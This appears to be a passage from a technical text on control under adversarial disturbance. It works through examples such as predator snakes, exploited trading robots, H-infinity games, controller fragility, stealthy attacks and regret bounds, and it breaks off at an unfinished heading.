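In some cases from nature and the stock market, the adversary arose without anyone creating it for a test. People noticed these cases because the exploitation worked, so the cases do not show how often controllers face such adversaries.

When a fish senses a sudden pressure wave, it bends into a C shape and darts away from the source. This fast reflex, called a "C-start", usually carries the fish away from danger. The tentacled snake, which lives in slow water in Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam, exploits it. The snake lies still with its neck bent in a J shape and waits for a fish to swim into the bend. Then it twitches its body on the side of the fish opposite the snake's head, and the fish flees from the twitch towards the snake's jaws.

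Kenneth Catania, a biologist at Vanderbilt University, described this behaviour in adult snakes in 2009. He also found that when a fish is at a right angle to the jaws, so that its reflex carries it sideways, the snake strikes where the fish's head is about to be. The strike begins before the fish moves and lasts only 30 to 40 milliseconds, too short a time for the snake to correct its aim.

Adult snakes could have learned this from hunting, so Catania (2010), in *Born Knowing*, tested newborn snakes that had never hunted a live fish. He fed them dead fish by hand and let them strike at live ones through a thin plastic sheet, which transmitted the pressure wave but kept the snakes from touching the fish. In 100 trials with ten snakes, the twitch set off the reflex 88 times, and in 74 of those the fish turned away from the snake's body. On average, the strikes passed 5.3 millimetres to the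 side of the fish's starting position, in the direction fish usually flee.

A second experiment showed that the snakes were not following the fish's movement. Catania replaced the plastic with glass, which blocked the pressure wave, so the fish never fled. Two newborn snakes, with ten trials each, still aimed an average of 6 millimetres to the side. In a subset of 21 trials, snakes struck downwards at the fish, and their aim matched the average position of a fleeing fish's head 26 milliseconds after the start of the strike.

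Catania concludes that the snakes' ability is at least partly inborn. The learning took place over many generations, as snakes whose twitch and aim suited the reflex caught more fish and left more offspring, so no individual snake had to work out a fish's control law by observation. The inherited prediction worked even on the fathead minnows Catania used, a North American species that tentacled snakes would never meet in the wild, because the reflex is similar in many kinds of fish.

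The snake swallows a fish much faster if it catches it by the head. When Catania fed young snakes by hand, they took about 15 seconds to swallow a fish they had taken by the head and about 63 seconds for one taken by the tail. In one trial, a snake that had started with the tail still had not managed to swallow the fish after 30 minutes.

This case supports the premise that an environment can select harmful disturbances without intent. It also shows why an exploitable control law may survive. Catania does not expect fish to evolve a counter-measure, because tentacled snakes are rare and the reflex is useful against most other predators. He did not test this expectation by comparing fish that live alongside the snakes with fish that do not. In the small plant, similarly, a gain of 0.62 remained the better choice as long as the adversary was active less than about 19% of the time.

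### Two traders and a pricing robot

In late 2007, two Norwegian day traders who did not know each other discovered the same weakness in a program belonging to Timber Hill, a firm that specialised in automated trading. All day, the program offered to buy certain shares on the Oslo stock exchange at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one, and the firm made its money from the difference. According to the judgment of Norges Høyesterett (2012), Norway's supreme court, the program raised both prices whenever someone bought from it, however few shares they bought, and lowered both whenever someone sold to it.

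To see how someone could make money from such a rule, suppose the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 101, and moves both prices by 1 krone after every trade.

1. The trader buys 1,000 shares at 101. The program now buys at 100 and sells at 102.
2. The trader makes four small purchases of 10 shares each, at 102, 103, 104 and 105. The program now buys at 104 and sells at 106.
3. The trader sells the 1,000 shares back at 104, then the other 40 at 103.

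The trader gains 3,000 kroner on the large block and loses 20 on the small purchases, for a profit of 2,980. Much as in the small plant, the trader profits from an uneven response. A purchase of 10 shares moves the price as much as a purchase of 1,000, so each share in the smaller purchase has a hundred times the effect. If the price moved by 1 krone per 1,000 shares instead, the four small purchases would barely change it, and the trader would lose about 1,000 kroner by selling the block back.

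The two traders learned the rule by watching orders and trades. They noticed that the prices moved automatically and guessed that a computer was setting them. One of them, Svend Egil Larsen, told a newspaper that a few trades against the program were enough to work out its behaviour, Information Age reported. The two found the weakness independently, which suggests that it was easy to find.

Besides knowing the rule, the traders needed shares that few other people were trading, because other buyers and sellers would have disturbed the pattern. For the same reason, they usually completed the sequence within a few minutes. They still lost money sometimes. Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances that earned about 243,000 kroner before fees, and the other with 30 that earned about 156,000. The exchange's surveillance system raised alarms several times, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange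 halted trading in one of the shares.

In 2010 a court in Oslo convicted both traders of market manipulation and gave them suspended prison sentences. An appeal court acquitted them the following year, and in May 2012 the supreme court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two. All five judges agreed that the conduct fitted the wording of the law, since the traders had bought shares to move the price rather than to own them. The judges disagreed about whether the conduct deserved punishment.

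Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, reached her conclusion with some doubt. She noted that the traders had acted openly, had made real purchases at real risk and had done little harm to the wider market. She also argued that a firm might reasonably choose a simple program and accept that some people will exploit it, because a better program could cost more than the losses. On this view, the criminal law should be cautious about restricting how other investors respond to a machine. The judgment does not establish that Timber Hill had weighed these costs.

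For the minority, Judge Tønder replied that a human trader who kept losing money like this would soon notice and stop. The program could not, so the two men could continue for months until someone intervened. Whatever its bearing on the legal question, this describes the danger of a fixed control law well, because the opponents had to learn the rule only once to profit from it repeatedly.

The traders' case comes closest of those in this section to meeting every premise of the argument. A working program's behavior was visible in public prices, outsiders learned its rule from them, the knowledge made their trades far more harmful than ordinary ones, and profit gave them a reason to use it. But the losses were small and ended when the people in charge learned of them. According to Norway's Supreme Court, Timber Hill stopped its practice of adjusting prices after every trade regardless of size.

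## Robust control: making knowledge of the controller worth little

The two traders made money because a small order moved Timber Hill's prices as much as a large one, so they could choose the orders that moved prices most per share. If a controller responded equally to every disturbance of a given strength, an opponent who knew its control law would gain nothing by choosing one of those disturbances over another. Robust control aims to get as close to this equal response as the plant allows.

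### H-infinity control as a game

Let the small plant, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), cost x² + u² per step, and let an opponent choose w. An opponent with no limits would push infinitely hard, so the game charges it γ² for each unit of energy, where the energy of a push is its square. The controller tries to lower, and the opponent to raise, the sum over all steps of

x² + u² − γ²w²

The charge γ² plays the same role as the weight θ on Hansen and colleagues' imagined agent. If the plant starts at x = 0 and the controller can keep this sum at or below zero whatever the opponent does, the total cost is at most γ² times the energy of the disturbance. The lowest γ² for which this is possible is the best worst-case gain that any controller can guarantee. The name "H-infinity" comes from a measure of the highest peak in a system's response across all frequencies. For linear systems, this peak equals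 the largest possible amplification of a disturbance, which is the square root of the worst-case gain (Liu and Seiler, 2023, *Robust Regret Optimal Control*).

Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard developed the treatment of H-infinity control as a game in a book published in 1991. The solution works backwards. Suppose that from state x the rest of the game is worth P·x² to the opponent, for some number P still to be found. Then P must satisfy

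P·x² = min over u, max over w, of [x² + u² − γ²w² + P·(x + u + w)²]

The opponent's best push is w = P(x + u)/(γ² − P), provided that P is less than γ². If P were larger, a push of size w from x = 0 would cost the opponent γ²w² and create a state worth more than that, so it would profit by pushing ever harder. Substituting the best push leaves the controller to minimise u² + M(x + u)², where M = Pγ²/(γ² − P). The answer is u = −g·x with g = M/(1 + M). Putting this back into the equation for P gives g = P − 1 and

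P² − P = γ²/(γ² − 1)

This is the game's Riccati equation for the small plant. In plants with many state variables, P is a matrix. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give the general equation in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, and the corresponding condition that every eigenvalue of P must be less than γ².

When γ² is very large, the penalty for pushing deters the opponent. The equation becomes P² − P = 1, so P is 1.618 and the controller's gain is 0.618, which is also the best gain against random noise. As γ² falls, P rises until both equal 2. No controller can therefore guarantee a worst-case gain below 2, and as γ² approaches 2, the controller's best gain approaches 1.

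A gain of 1 achieves this. The state then always equals the latest push, and the next control removes it. Each push w adds w² in error and w² in effort, so the total is exactly twice the disturbance's energy, whether the disturbance is constant, alternating or random.

When P is less than γ², the quantity in brackets curves upwards in u and downwards in w. Unlike matching pennies, it therefore has a saddle point in pure strategies, so the order of moves does not matter and the controller loses nothing by announcing its control before the opponent pushes. The guarantee still holds when the control law is published, because a bound that holds for every disturbance also holds for the ones a well-informed opponent would choose. Measured by worst-case gain, the exploitability of a controller gain of 1 is zero. At a controller gain of 0.618 it is 1.618, because a constant push produces a cost of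 3.618 times its energy, whereas a controller gain of 1 would have held this to 2.

### The price of robustness

For a controller gain g between 0 and 1, the average cost under random pushes of variance 1 is (1 + g²)/(g(2 − g)), and the worst-case gain is 1 + 1/g².

| Gain | Average cost, random pushes | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.618 |
| 0.667 | 1.625 | 3.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.71 | 2.56 |
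| 0.9 | 1.83 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

Full robustness raises the ordinary cost by 24% and lowers the worst-case gain by 45%. The first steps toward it add much less to the ordinary cost than the last ones. Moving from 0.618 to 0.667 raises the ordinary cost by 0.4% and lowers the worst-case gain by 10%, because the ordinary cost is nearly flat around its minimum, while the worst-case gain is already falling steeply there.

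A designer who is unsure whether there is an adversary should usually choose a gain between 0.618 and 1. If an adversary is active about 19% of the time, those two gains both give an average loss of 2 per step, while a gain of 0.8 gives 1.87.

Lee and colleagues give a way to choose the compromise. In their model, random noise and an adversary act on the plant together. The adversary sees the state, the control and the current noise, but its average energy is limited. The best controller is again the solution of the H-infinity game for some γ². Their algorithm finds this value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values until the adversary's energy matches its limit. In the small plant, when the adversary has the same average energy as the noise, γ² is about 3.7 and the gain is 0.77. If this adversary never appears, the controller performs about 4% worse than one designed for noise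 alone.

Lee and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on the performance lost to robustness for general linear plants. Both bounds shrink with the fourth power of γ, so a designer who can accept a γ² ten times as high loses about a hundredth as much performance. In the small plant, the loss is 0.007 per step at γ² = 10 and 0.00006 at γ² = 100. The loss is small if the controls can easily move every part of the state, and large if disturbances build up strongly in some part of the state under the ordinary controller. A follow-up paper, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023), extends the analysis to controllers that must estimate the state from imperfect sensors. In its simulations, a plant that was both hard to steer and hard to observe lost more performance than either difficulty alone would suggest.

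Some researchers consider the worst-case gain too pessimistic and instead compare the controller with an ideal one that knows all future disturbances. They measure either the controller's regret or its competitive ratio, which is its cost divided by the ideal controller's. Liu and Seiler include these measures and the worst-case gain in a single framework, which also lets the designer choose a mixture of them.

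The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two controllers. If the pushes in the small plant alternate between +1 and −1, a controller that knows this in advance can hold the cost to 0.2 per step by letting the pushes cancel each other. With a gain of 1, the cost is ten times as high. With a gain of 0.618, it is 3.6 times as high as with perfect foresight, and this ratio is the same for steady oscillations of every frequency. The gain of 0.618 is therefore better by competitive ratio, which is a sensible criterion for a designer who wants to avoid wasted effort in unpredictable weather. But the worst-case gain is the better measure against an opponent who wants to do damage, because the opponent cares how large the damage is, not how it compares with what foresight could have achieved.

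### Disturbances outside the game

The guarantee covers only the kinds of disturbance that the designer included in the game. Suppose an adversary cannot push the small plant but can add an error to the sensor reading. With a gain of 1, which is the best gain against pushes, an error that alternates between +1 and −1 makes the state swing between −1 and 1 and the control between −2 and 2, for a cost of 5 per step. With a gain of 0.618, the cost is 1 per step for this error and for any other steady oscillation of equal energy.

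A designer can add false readings to the game, as *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* does, but this makes the problem harder because the solution then involves several Riccati equations that depend on each other. The paper offers an algorithm that works well in practice, though nobody has proved that it always converges.

The game also protects against some errors in the designer's model of the plant. At γ² = 10, the opponent's best push in the small plant is 0.2(x + u). Under this attack, the plant behaves exactly like an undisturbed plant in which x(k+1) = 1.2(x(k) + u(k)), so the same controller suits both. In *Robust Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Jongeneel, Summers and Mohajerin Esfahani build on this equivalence to show that solving the game also gives the exact best linear controller for a certain set of possible plants. But this set depends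 on the controller, so the designer finds out which errors the design covers only after solving the game.

Liu and Seiler stress that a model error can make a stable loop unstable, which a bounded disturbance cannot do. If the pump in the water tank is 2.5 times as strong as the designer believes, a gain of 1 multiplies each error by −1.5, so the errors grow. A gain of 0.618 multiplies each error by about −0.55, so they die out. Even with a low worst-case gain against pushes, the designer still needs to check how wrong the model can be.

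### When no controller is strong enough

So far the controller could push as hard as it liked. Real pumps and motors have limits, and then some plants are beyond saving. Consider a plant whose errors grow by half at each step if nothing is done:

x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with u between −1 and 1

If the adversary's pushes are never larger than 0.6, the control u = −1.5x is enough. It cancels the old state, so the next state is just the latest push. This control stays within its limit as long as the state is no larger than 2/3, which is always true once the state is a single push of at most 0.6.

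Now suppose the adversary can push with a strength of 0.7. Starting from zero, it waits to see the control and pushes in the same direction, so the state ends up at least 0.7 away from zero. At the next step this distance grows to 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, and the control can remove at most 1, which leaves at least 0.05. The adversary's next push brings the distance to at least 0.75. The following distances are at least 0.83, 0.94 and 1.11, and after thirteen steps the distance has passed 10. The same thing happens for any strength above 2/3, but more slowly the closer the strength is to 2/3.

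Knowing the control law hardly helps the adversary here, because no control law works. Once the state is more than 2/3 from zero, the adversary needs to know only which side of zero it is on. At the start, it can choose the direction of each push by tossing a coin, without seeing the control, until a push takes the state past 2/3. Pushes of strength 0.7 in random directions would also drive the state out eventually, but they would have to line up by chance. Ten in a row in the same direction are enough, and a fair coin takes about a thousand tosses on average to produce such a run, although some mixed sequences would drive the state out sooner.

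Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025) prove general results of this kind in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*. For a plant with one state variable that grows by a factor λ of 1 or more at each step, the critical strength is the control limit divided by λ, provided the permitted range is not too small. Beyond that minimum, the size of the range does not affect the critical strength, so widening the range only delays failure. In a plant whose errors shrink without control, the critical strength does depend on the range. For example, it is 3 if errors halve at each step, the control limit is 1 and the state must stay between −4 and 4.

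Who moves first makes a large difference. Trodden and colleagues assume that the controller sees the state but not the coming push. If the controller could also see the push before acting, it could hold the plant with λ = 1.5 against any strength below 1. An adversary who sees the control can cancel it with an equal and opposite push and let the plant run away by itself, but this takes a strength of 1. The bound of 2/3 therefore shows that an adversary can win without being able to cancel the control.

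In plants with several state variables, Trodden and colleagues look for a direction in which the plant is unstable and the control is weak, then treat movement in that direction as a plant with one variable. In one example, a single actuator can push up to 1 one way and 0.5 the other. One part of the plant grows by a factor of 1.2, and another grows by a factor of 1.5 while changing sign. The slower-growing part is the weak point because the actuator affects it less. According to their formula, a disturbance of 0.29 on each variable guarantees failure. The formulas show when control must fail, but they don't guarantee that it will succeed against weaker disturbances. In some of their tests the true critical strength matched the formula, and in others it was lower.

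Detecting the attack helps an operator in this position only if the operator can stop it at its source. Otherwise, the designer has to have chosen strong enough motors and pumps beforehand. For the plant with λ = 1.5, they must be at least 1.5 times as strong as the worst push the designer wants the plant to withstand.

### Controllers that fail when their numbers change slightly

H-infinity guarantees apply to a control law, but a working controller carries out that law only approximately, because its chip rounds the coefficients and its components age. *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) showed by examples that several standard methods of optimal and robust design, including H-infinity, can produce controllers that become unstable after vanishingly small changes to their own coefficients. If this is right, a controller could be safe from every disturbance in the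 game and still fail because its coefficients were stored with too few digits.

Pertti Mäkilä objected to this claim in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). He argued that the problem was already well known, that the examples were poorly chosen, and that a designer could fix the problem either by optimising for something else or by implementing the controller differently. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all of these points in their reply.

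In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio (2007) reexamined the original examples and found a flaw in how Keel and Bhattacharyya had measured fragility. One example, a controller for a magnetic suspension system, has fourteen coefficients that range in size from about 1,500 to nearly 10¹⁸. Keel and Bhattacharyya treated the coefficients as a point in space and looked for the nearest point at which the loop becomes unstable. They divided the distance between the two points by the original point's distance from zero, got about 10⁻¹⁵, and concluded that the controller could tolerate a change of only about 10⁻¹³% in its coefficients. But the change they had found was almost entirely an 80% cut in the smallest coefficient, and it looked tiny only because the largest coefficient is so large. When Moreira and Basilio let every coefficient vary by the same percentage, the controller could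 tolerate 6.58%.

Even after this correction, the tolerance can be very small. In the best-known example, it rises from 0.00002% to 0.04%, but rounding to four significant digits can change a coefficient by more than that, up to 0.05%. Moreira and Basilio blame the design goal for this rather than H-infinity methods in general. The designers had optimised only the factor by which the loop's gain can increase before the loop becomes unstable, and that goal did not penalise controllers that were poor in other respects.

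Optimisation can also lead to fragile designs for a mathematical reason. *Maximizing the Closed Loop Asymptotic Decay Rate for the Two-Mass-Spring Control Problem* looks for the controller that makes the vibrations of two masses joined by a spring die out as fast as possible. The motion has six components, and the one that decays most slowly determines how long the vibrations last. The best design gives all six the same decay rate, 0.7746. These rates are the roots of a polynomial, and when six roots coincide, a change of size ε in the polynomial can move them by about the sixth root of ε. A change of one part in a million can move them by about 0.1. When the researchers rounded the controller's coefficients to five digits, the slowest rate fell to 0.66. The loop remained stable but lost much of the improvement from optimisation.

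It is therefore sensible to check controllers for fragility and design against it. *Robust non-fragile LQ controllers* (Abdallah, Famularo and colleagues, 1998) proposed ways to do this when each gain may be off by some percentage, using convex programming, a type of optimisation that computers solve reliably. In the small plant, the least fragile controller happens to be the most robust against pushes too. The loop is stable for gains between 0 and 2, so a gain of 1 tolerates an error of up to 1 in either direction, more than any other gain.

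In *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains*, Li, Shakouri and Camlibel (2025) study a harder case, where the designer knows the plant only from recordings. They call a gain extremely fragile if it stabilises every plant that fits the data, but any change to it, however small, would fail for some of those plants. For example, suppose the plant is x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k), and all the recordings come from a loop with a gain of 0.5 and show the state halving at each step. The designer then knows only that a − 0.5b = 0.5. A gain of 0.5 is certain to work, because the recordings show it working. With a gain of 0.51, the state is multiplied by 0.5 − 0.01b at each step, and the recordings don't rule out b = 200, which would make the loop unstable. The same ambiguity protected the plant from an eavesdropper, but here it means the plant's owner can't be sure that the loop will tolerate even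 a tiny error in the gain. Varied recordings remove this ambiguity. The researchers show how to compute a gain's tolerance directly from the data, and how to find the gain with the largest tolerance they can guarantee.

Fragility matters more when there is an adversary, because small errors may be deliberate. Li, Shakouri and Camlibel list tampering with the design data as a possible cause of a wrong gain, and *BADControl* used this method to make cruise controllers easier to crash.

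### Attackers who want to stay hidden

Most real attackers have something to lose if the operator notices them. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses this to interpret the penalty γ², which may otherwise seem arbitrary because real attackers face no such penalty for their disturbances.

In Patil and colleagues' model, the attacker replaces the plant's natural noise with a signal designed to look like it. The controller can run the best possible statistical test on the signal and shut the plant down if the test indicates an attack. The measure of how easy the attack is to detect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is the average evidence of an attack, in logarithmic units, that the signal gives. If D is 0.08, for example, the chances of a false alarm and a missed attack add up to at least 0.8 whatever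 test the controller uses. The attacker maximises the average cost minus λD, where λ is the damage it would give up to lower D by one unit.

This game is also a form of H-infinity control. If the natural noise follows a bell curve with variance 1, adding a push of size w adds w²/2 to D. A penalty of λ on evidence is therefore a penalty of λ/2 on energy, so γ² = λ/2. Against an attacker with λ = 20, the small plant needs a gain of 0.667. If λ is below 4, the attacker cares so little about detection that no controller can limit the cost, and the operator has to rely on the shutdown. The game is also equivalent to risk-sensitive control, much as planning against Hansen and colleagues' imagined agent was equivalent to being averse to risk.

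For nonlinear plants, there is usually no simple formula for the solution. Patil and colleagues compute it by simulating many random runs of the plant and averaging them, weighting each run according to the total penalty it incurred. The method needs a simulator but no equations, and either the controller or the attacker can use it while the plant is running. It requires a particular balance between the noise and the penalty on control, so that the penalty is small where the noise is strong. In simulations of a wheeled robot navigating and a car using cruise control, an attacker could covertly steer the system into unsafe regions, and the controller could adapt its policy to resist.

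The model's main weakness is its assumption that both players know λ. An operator can only guess how much an attacker fears detection, and a guess that is too high leads to too little protection. Patil and colleagues also acknowledge that D may be a poor measure of stealth in short attacks.

### Learning the opponent's strategy without relying on it

Preparing for every opponent is wasteful if the opponent is mild. A controller could instead estimate what its opponent is doing and adapt, but it would be vulnerable whenever the estimate was wrong. Bianchin, Lefringhausen and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in *A Set-Theoretic Robust Control Approach for Linear Quadratic Games with Unknown Counterparts*. Their controller tracks every strategy the opponent might still be using and chooses a control law that keeps the system stable against all of them.

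Suppose the opponent in the small plant pushes by h·x plus a deviation no larger than 0.1, and the controller does not know h. The controller knows its own control, so it can work out each push from the change in the state. A push of 0.5 at state 2 means that h is between 0.2 and 0.3. A push of 1.3 at state 5 narrows this to between 0.24 and 0.28. The loop multiplies the state by 1 + h − g, where g is the controller's gain, so any gain between 0.28 and 2.24 is stable against every opponent strategy consistent with these observations. The controller can choose the gain in this range that minimizes its objective function, and new observations can widen the range but never narrow it.

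With several state variables, the possible strategies form a solid with flat faces, and each observation may rule out part of it. The controller checks stability only at the corners, which is enough to guarantee it everywhere inside. Bianchin and colleagues prove that the two players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. The intended applications are robots that work with people and cars that assist their drivers, where the "opponent" has its own goals but is not trying to do harm.

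Against a real enemy, the controller depends mostly on its assumption about deviations. An opponent could push by 0.25x for weeks, let the controller settle on a gain of 0.8, and then switch to 1.5x. The controller could detect from the first large push that its assumption was wrong, but by then each step would be multiplying the error by 1.7. It would have to raise its gain above 1.5 before the error became too large for its motors to correct. A designer who expects such a switch can allow for larger deviations from the start, but the controller then rules out fewer strategies and gains less from what it learns.

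## Randomised strategies and announcing them in advance

In the small plant, a control between two extremes works better than either extreme, so the controller does not need to randomise. But some decisions have no intermediate option. Suppose one guard has to protect a depot and a shed that are too far apart to watch at the same time. An attack on the unguarded depot causes a loss of 3, an attack on the unguarded shed causes a loss of 1, and an attack on the guarded site fails.

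### One guard and two sites

If the guard always watches the depot, an intruder who knows this attacks the shed, and the loss is 1. If the guard always watches the shed, the intruder attacks the depot, and the loss is 3. The loss is therefore at least 1 with any fixed choice.

If the guard instead chooses at random each night, watching the depot with probability p and the shed otherwise, an attack on the depot causes an average loss of 3(1 − p) and an attack on the shed causes an average loss of p. The larger of these two losses is smallest when they are equal, at p = 3/4, where both are 0.75. An intruder who has read the guard's instructions can therefore cause an average loss of at most 0.75. This is also the value of the game, because an intruder who attacks the shed with probability 3/4 and the depot otherwise causes an average loss of 0.75 whatever the guard does.

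Randomising with the wrong probabilities can be worse than not randomising. A guard who tosses a fair coin, for example, loses 1.5 on average to an intruder who attacks the depot. The guard's choices must also be unpredictable. A guard with a fixed rota of three nights at the depot and the fourth at the shed matches the frequencies of the best mixed strategy, but an intruder who knows the rota attacks the shed on the first three nights and the depot on the fourth, for an average loss of 1.5 a night.

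Randomising helps most when the sites are about equally valuable. If the sites are worth a and b, with a the larger, the best fixed choice loses b and the best mixed strategy loses ab/(a + b) on average. The mixed strategy therefore halves the loss when the sites are equally valuable, but reduces it by only about 1% when they are worth 100 and 1.

These figures are averages. The mixed strategy leaves the depot unguarded one night in four, and an attack on one of those nights loses the owner the full 3. If a loss of 3 would bankrupt the owner and a loss of 1 would not, the guard should stay at the depot every night.

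### When a coin adds nothing

The guard has to randomise only because standing halfway between the sites protects neither. Suppose there are four guards, and each one at a site prevents a quarter of the damage there. With three at the depot and one at the shed, the owner loses 0.75 whichever site is attacked. This equals the average loss under the mixed strategy, but the owner doesn't have to randomise and never risks losing 3.

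Randomising hurts the controller in the one-round plant game. The control u = −x holds the cost to 1. If the controller adds 0.5 or −0.5 to this at random, an opponent who pushes by +1 causes a cost of 2.25 or 0.25 with equal probability, which averages 1.25. Randomising can't improve the controller's guarantee in the H-infinity game either, because that game has a saddle point in pure strategies. A controller may still add random signals to expose tampering.

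When the players see different things, it is harder to tell whether randomising would help, because each has information to hide. Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information*, study one spacecraft chasing another, where each has its own noisy measurements and can interfere with the other's sensors. The researchers start with one player doing nothing, compute the other's best response, then the best response to that, and so on. Each response is a linear control law with no randomisation, but it has to estimate more than the last one did: first where the spacecraft are, then what the opponent believes about that, then what the opponent believes about those beliefs.

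In the simulations, the value of the game stopped changing after a few rounds, so deeper layers of belief made little difference to it. The best response to a linear law in this game is itself linear, so if this process ends at a saddle point, neither player would gain by randomising. The simulations make such an ending plausible but do not prove that a saddle point exists.

### A predictor that the adversary can copy

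Using a coin to choose its guesses also protects the bit predictor against an adversary program that runs a copy of it. The adversary can learn the probability of each guess from the copy, but not which guess the coin will produce.

A theorem about repeated choices shows how much the coin is worth. A player chooses among N actions in each of n rounds, every loss is between 0 and 1, and after each round the player learns what every action would have lost. Let Lᵢ be the total that action i would have lost so far. The player picks action i with probability proportional to e^(−ηLᵢ), where η = √(8·ln N / n), so actions with good records become more likely. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove that whatever the adversary does,

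(player's expected loss) − (loss of the best single action) ≤ √((n/2)·ln N)

The left-hand side is the player's expected regret. For the bit predictor, the two actions are "guess 0" and "guess 1", and each wrong guess counts as a loss of 1. With 10,000 bits, the bound is √(5,000 × 0.693), or about 59. On average, the predictor therefore makes at most 59 more errors than always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, whichever does better.

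In this case η is about 0.024. When 0s and 1s have been equally common, the predictor guesses each with probability 1/2. It guesses 1 with probability 0.56 if there have been ten more 1s than 0s, and with probability 0.91 if there have been a hundred more.

Suppose the adversary runs a copy of the predictor and always outputs the bit that the predictor is less likely to guess, or 1 if there is a tie. This again produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The deterministic predictor that followed the majority made 10,000 errors on this sequence. The randomised predictor makes about 5,029 errors on average, and always guessing the same bit gives 5,000.

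No other sequence can cause many more errors on average. One of the two constant guesses is wrong at most 5,000 times, so the predictor's expected number of errors never exceeds 5,059. A predictor that tossed a fair coin would do slightly better in the worst case, with 5,000 expected errors on every sequence, but it would do no better on a lopsided one. If 9,000 of the bits are 1s, the fair coin still makes 5,000 errors on average, while the weighted predictor makes at most 1,059.

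The guarantee holds even if the adversary sees every past guess, as long as the predictor bases its probabilities only on past bits. Bad luck can raise the actual number of errors, but with probability 0.99 the predictor makes at most 211 more errors than the better constant guess. The guarantee fails if the adversary can see the current toss before choosing the bit, because the adversary can then make the predictor wrong 10,000 times, as it could if there were no coin.

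Thomas Cover showed in 1967 that the best possible figure for two actions is about √(n/2π), which for 10,000 bits is 40 rather than 59. No predictor can do better than this. If the bits are fair coin tosses, every predictor makes 5,000 errors on average, but one of the two bits will usually be somewhat more common by chance, and always guessing that bit gives about 4,960 errors on average.

Cover's predictor calculates the probability that the less common bit so far would overtake the other if the remaining bits were coin tosses, counting a tie as half, and guesses that bit with that probability. Halfway through the 10,000 bits, with a gap of 100, that probability is about 8%. The number of steps needed to prepare the predictor grows with the square of n. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella, 2022) gives a method that needs only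 a fixed amount of work per round, handles any losses between 0 and 1, and has a regret of at most √(n/2π) + 1.3.

All of these bounds compare the predictor with a short list of alternatives, so a designer has to choose the list well. If the list contains only the two constant guesses, the predictor gets half of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 wrong, even though the pattern is simple. Adding "repeat the last bit" and "switch from the last bit" to the list raises the bound from 59 to 83, but the expected number of errors on that sequence is then at most 83. An adversary with a copy of the new predictor would produce a less regular sequence.

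### Adversaries that respond to past actions

Regret compares the player's loss with what the player would have lost by taking another action against the same moves by the adversary. But an adversary that reacts to the player would have moved differently if the player had acted differently. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, therefore define policy regret, which compares the player's loss with what the player would have lost by repeating one action from the start, with the adversary reacting to that action. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also finds that ordinary regret has no natural meaning when the adversary is adaptive.

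Arora and colleagues prove that no player can guarantee a policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In their proof, the adversary finds an action that the player is likely to choose in the first round. If the player chooses it, the player loses 1 in every later round, whatever they do. Otherwise, the player loses nothing in any round. With two actions, the adversary can pick one that the player chooses with probability at least 1/2, so the player's expected loss over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000 or more. The player would have lost nothing by using the other action throughout. The player's ordinary regret is still zero, because after the first round every action leads to the same loss.

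This adversary wins because the player cannot undo the first move, so learning later does not help. A controller faces the same problem whenever one early action can do permanent damage.

A second example from Arora and colleagues is closer to the copying argument. EXP3 is a standard randomised learning method for players who see only the loss of the action they took. The adversary runs a copy of EXP3's calculations and assigns each action a loss equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. EXP3 keeps shifting probability away from whichever action it favours, so the probabilities even out, and with two actions it loses about 1/2 per round. A player who stuck to one action would soon lose almost nothing, because the adversary's copy would learn to give that action a low probability. A copy can therefore be useful to an adversary even when the player's random draws are secret.

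The player can do better if the adversary's reaction depends only on the player's last m actions. The player can then hold each action for a block of more than m rounds. After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary reacts as if the player had always used that action, so the average loss over the block is a fair sample of the loss that action causes. Arora and colleagues show that feeding these averages to an ordinary learning method keeps policy regret low. For a fixed number of actions, policy regret over n rounds grows as n^(2/3), compared with about √n for ordinary regret.

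A player can have low policy regret and still do very badly. Suppose that in matching pennies Even always copies Odd's last penny, which requires remembering only one round. Odd would lose nearly every round by always playing heads or always playing tails, so Odd could lose almost every round and have almost no policy regret. Odd would lose only about half the rounds by tossing a fair coin, and would win nearly all of them by alternating. Repeating an action for a block of rounds is a good way to learn how an adversary reacts, but it makes the player predictable during that block.

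In some tasks, randomising gives no protection against an adversary who sees past actions. One example is a repair service that has to send vans to calls as they come in. Researchers judge such a service by its competitive ratio, which compares its performance with that of an ideal service that knows all the calls in advance. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues showed in *On the power of randomization in on-line algorithms* that randomisation has severely limited power against adaptive adversaries. Boyar, Ellen and Larsen (2020) summarise the classic result in *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries*. If a randomised method can guarantee some ratio against the strongest adversary usually considered, a deterministic method can guarantee it too.

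The repair service hears each call before responding, and the adversary sees the response before making the next call. The guard and the intruder, by contrast, choose at the same time, so the intruder acts without knowing the guard's latest toss.

### Gaining by announcing a strategy

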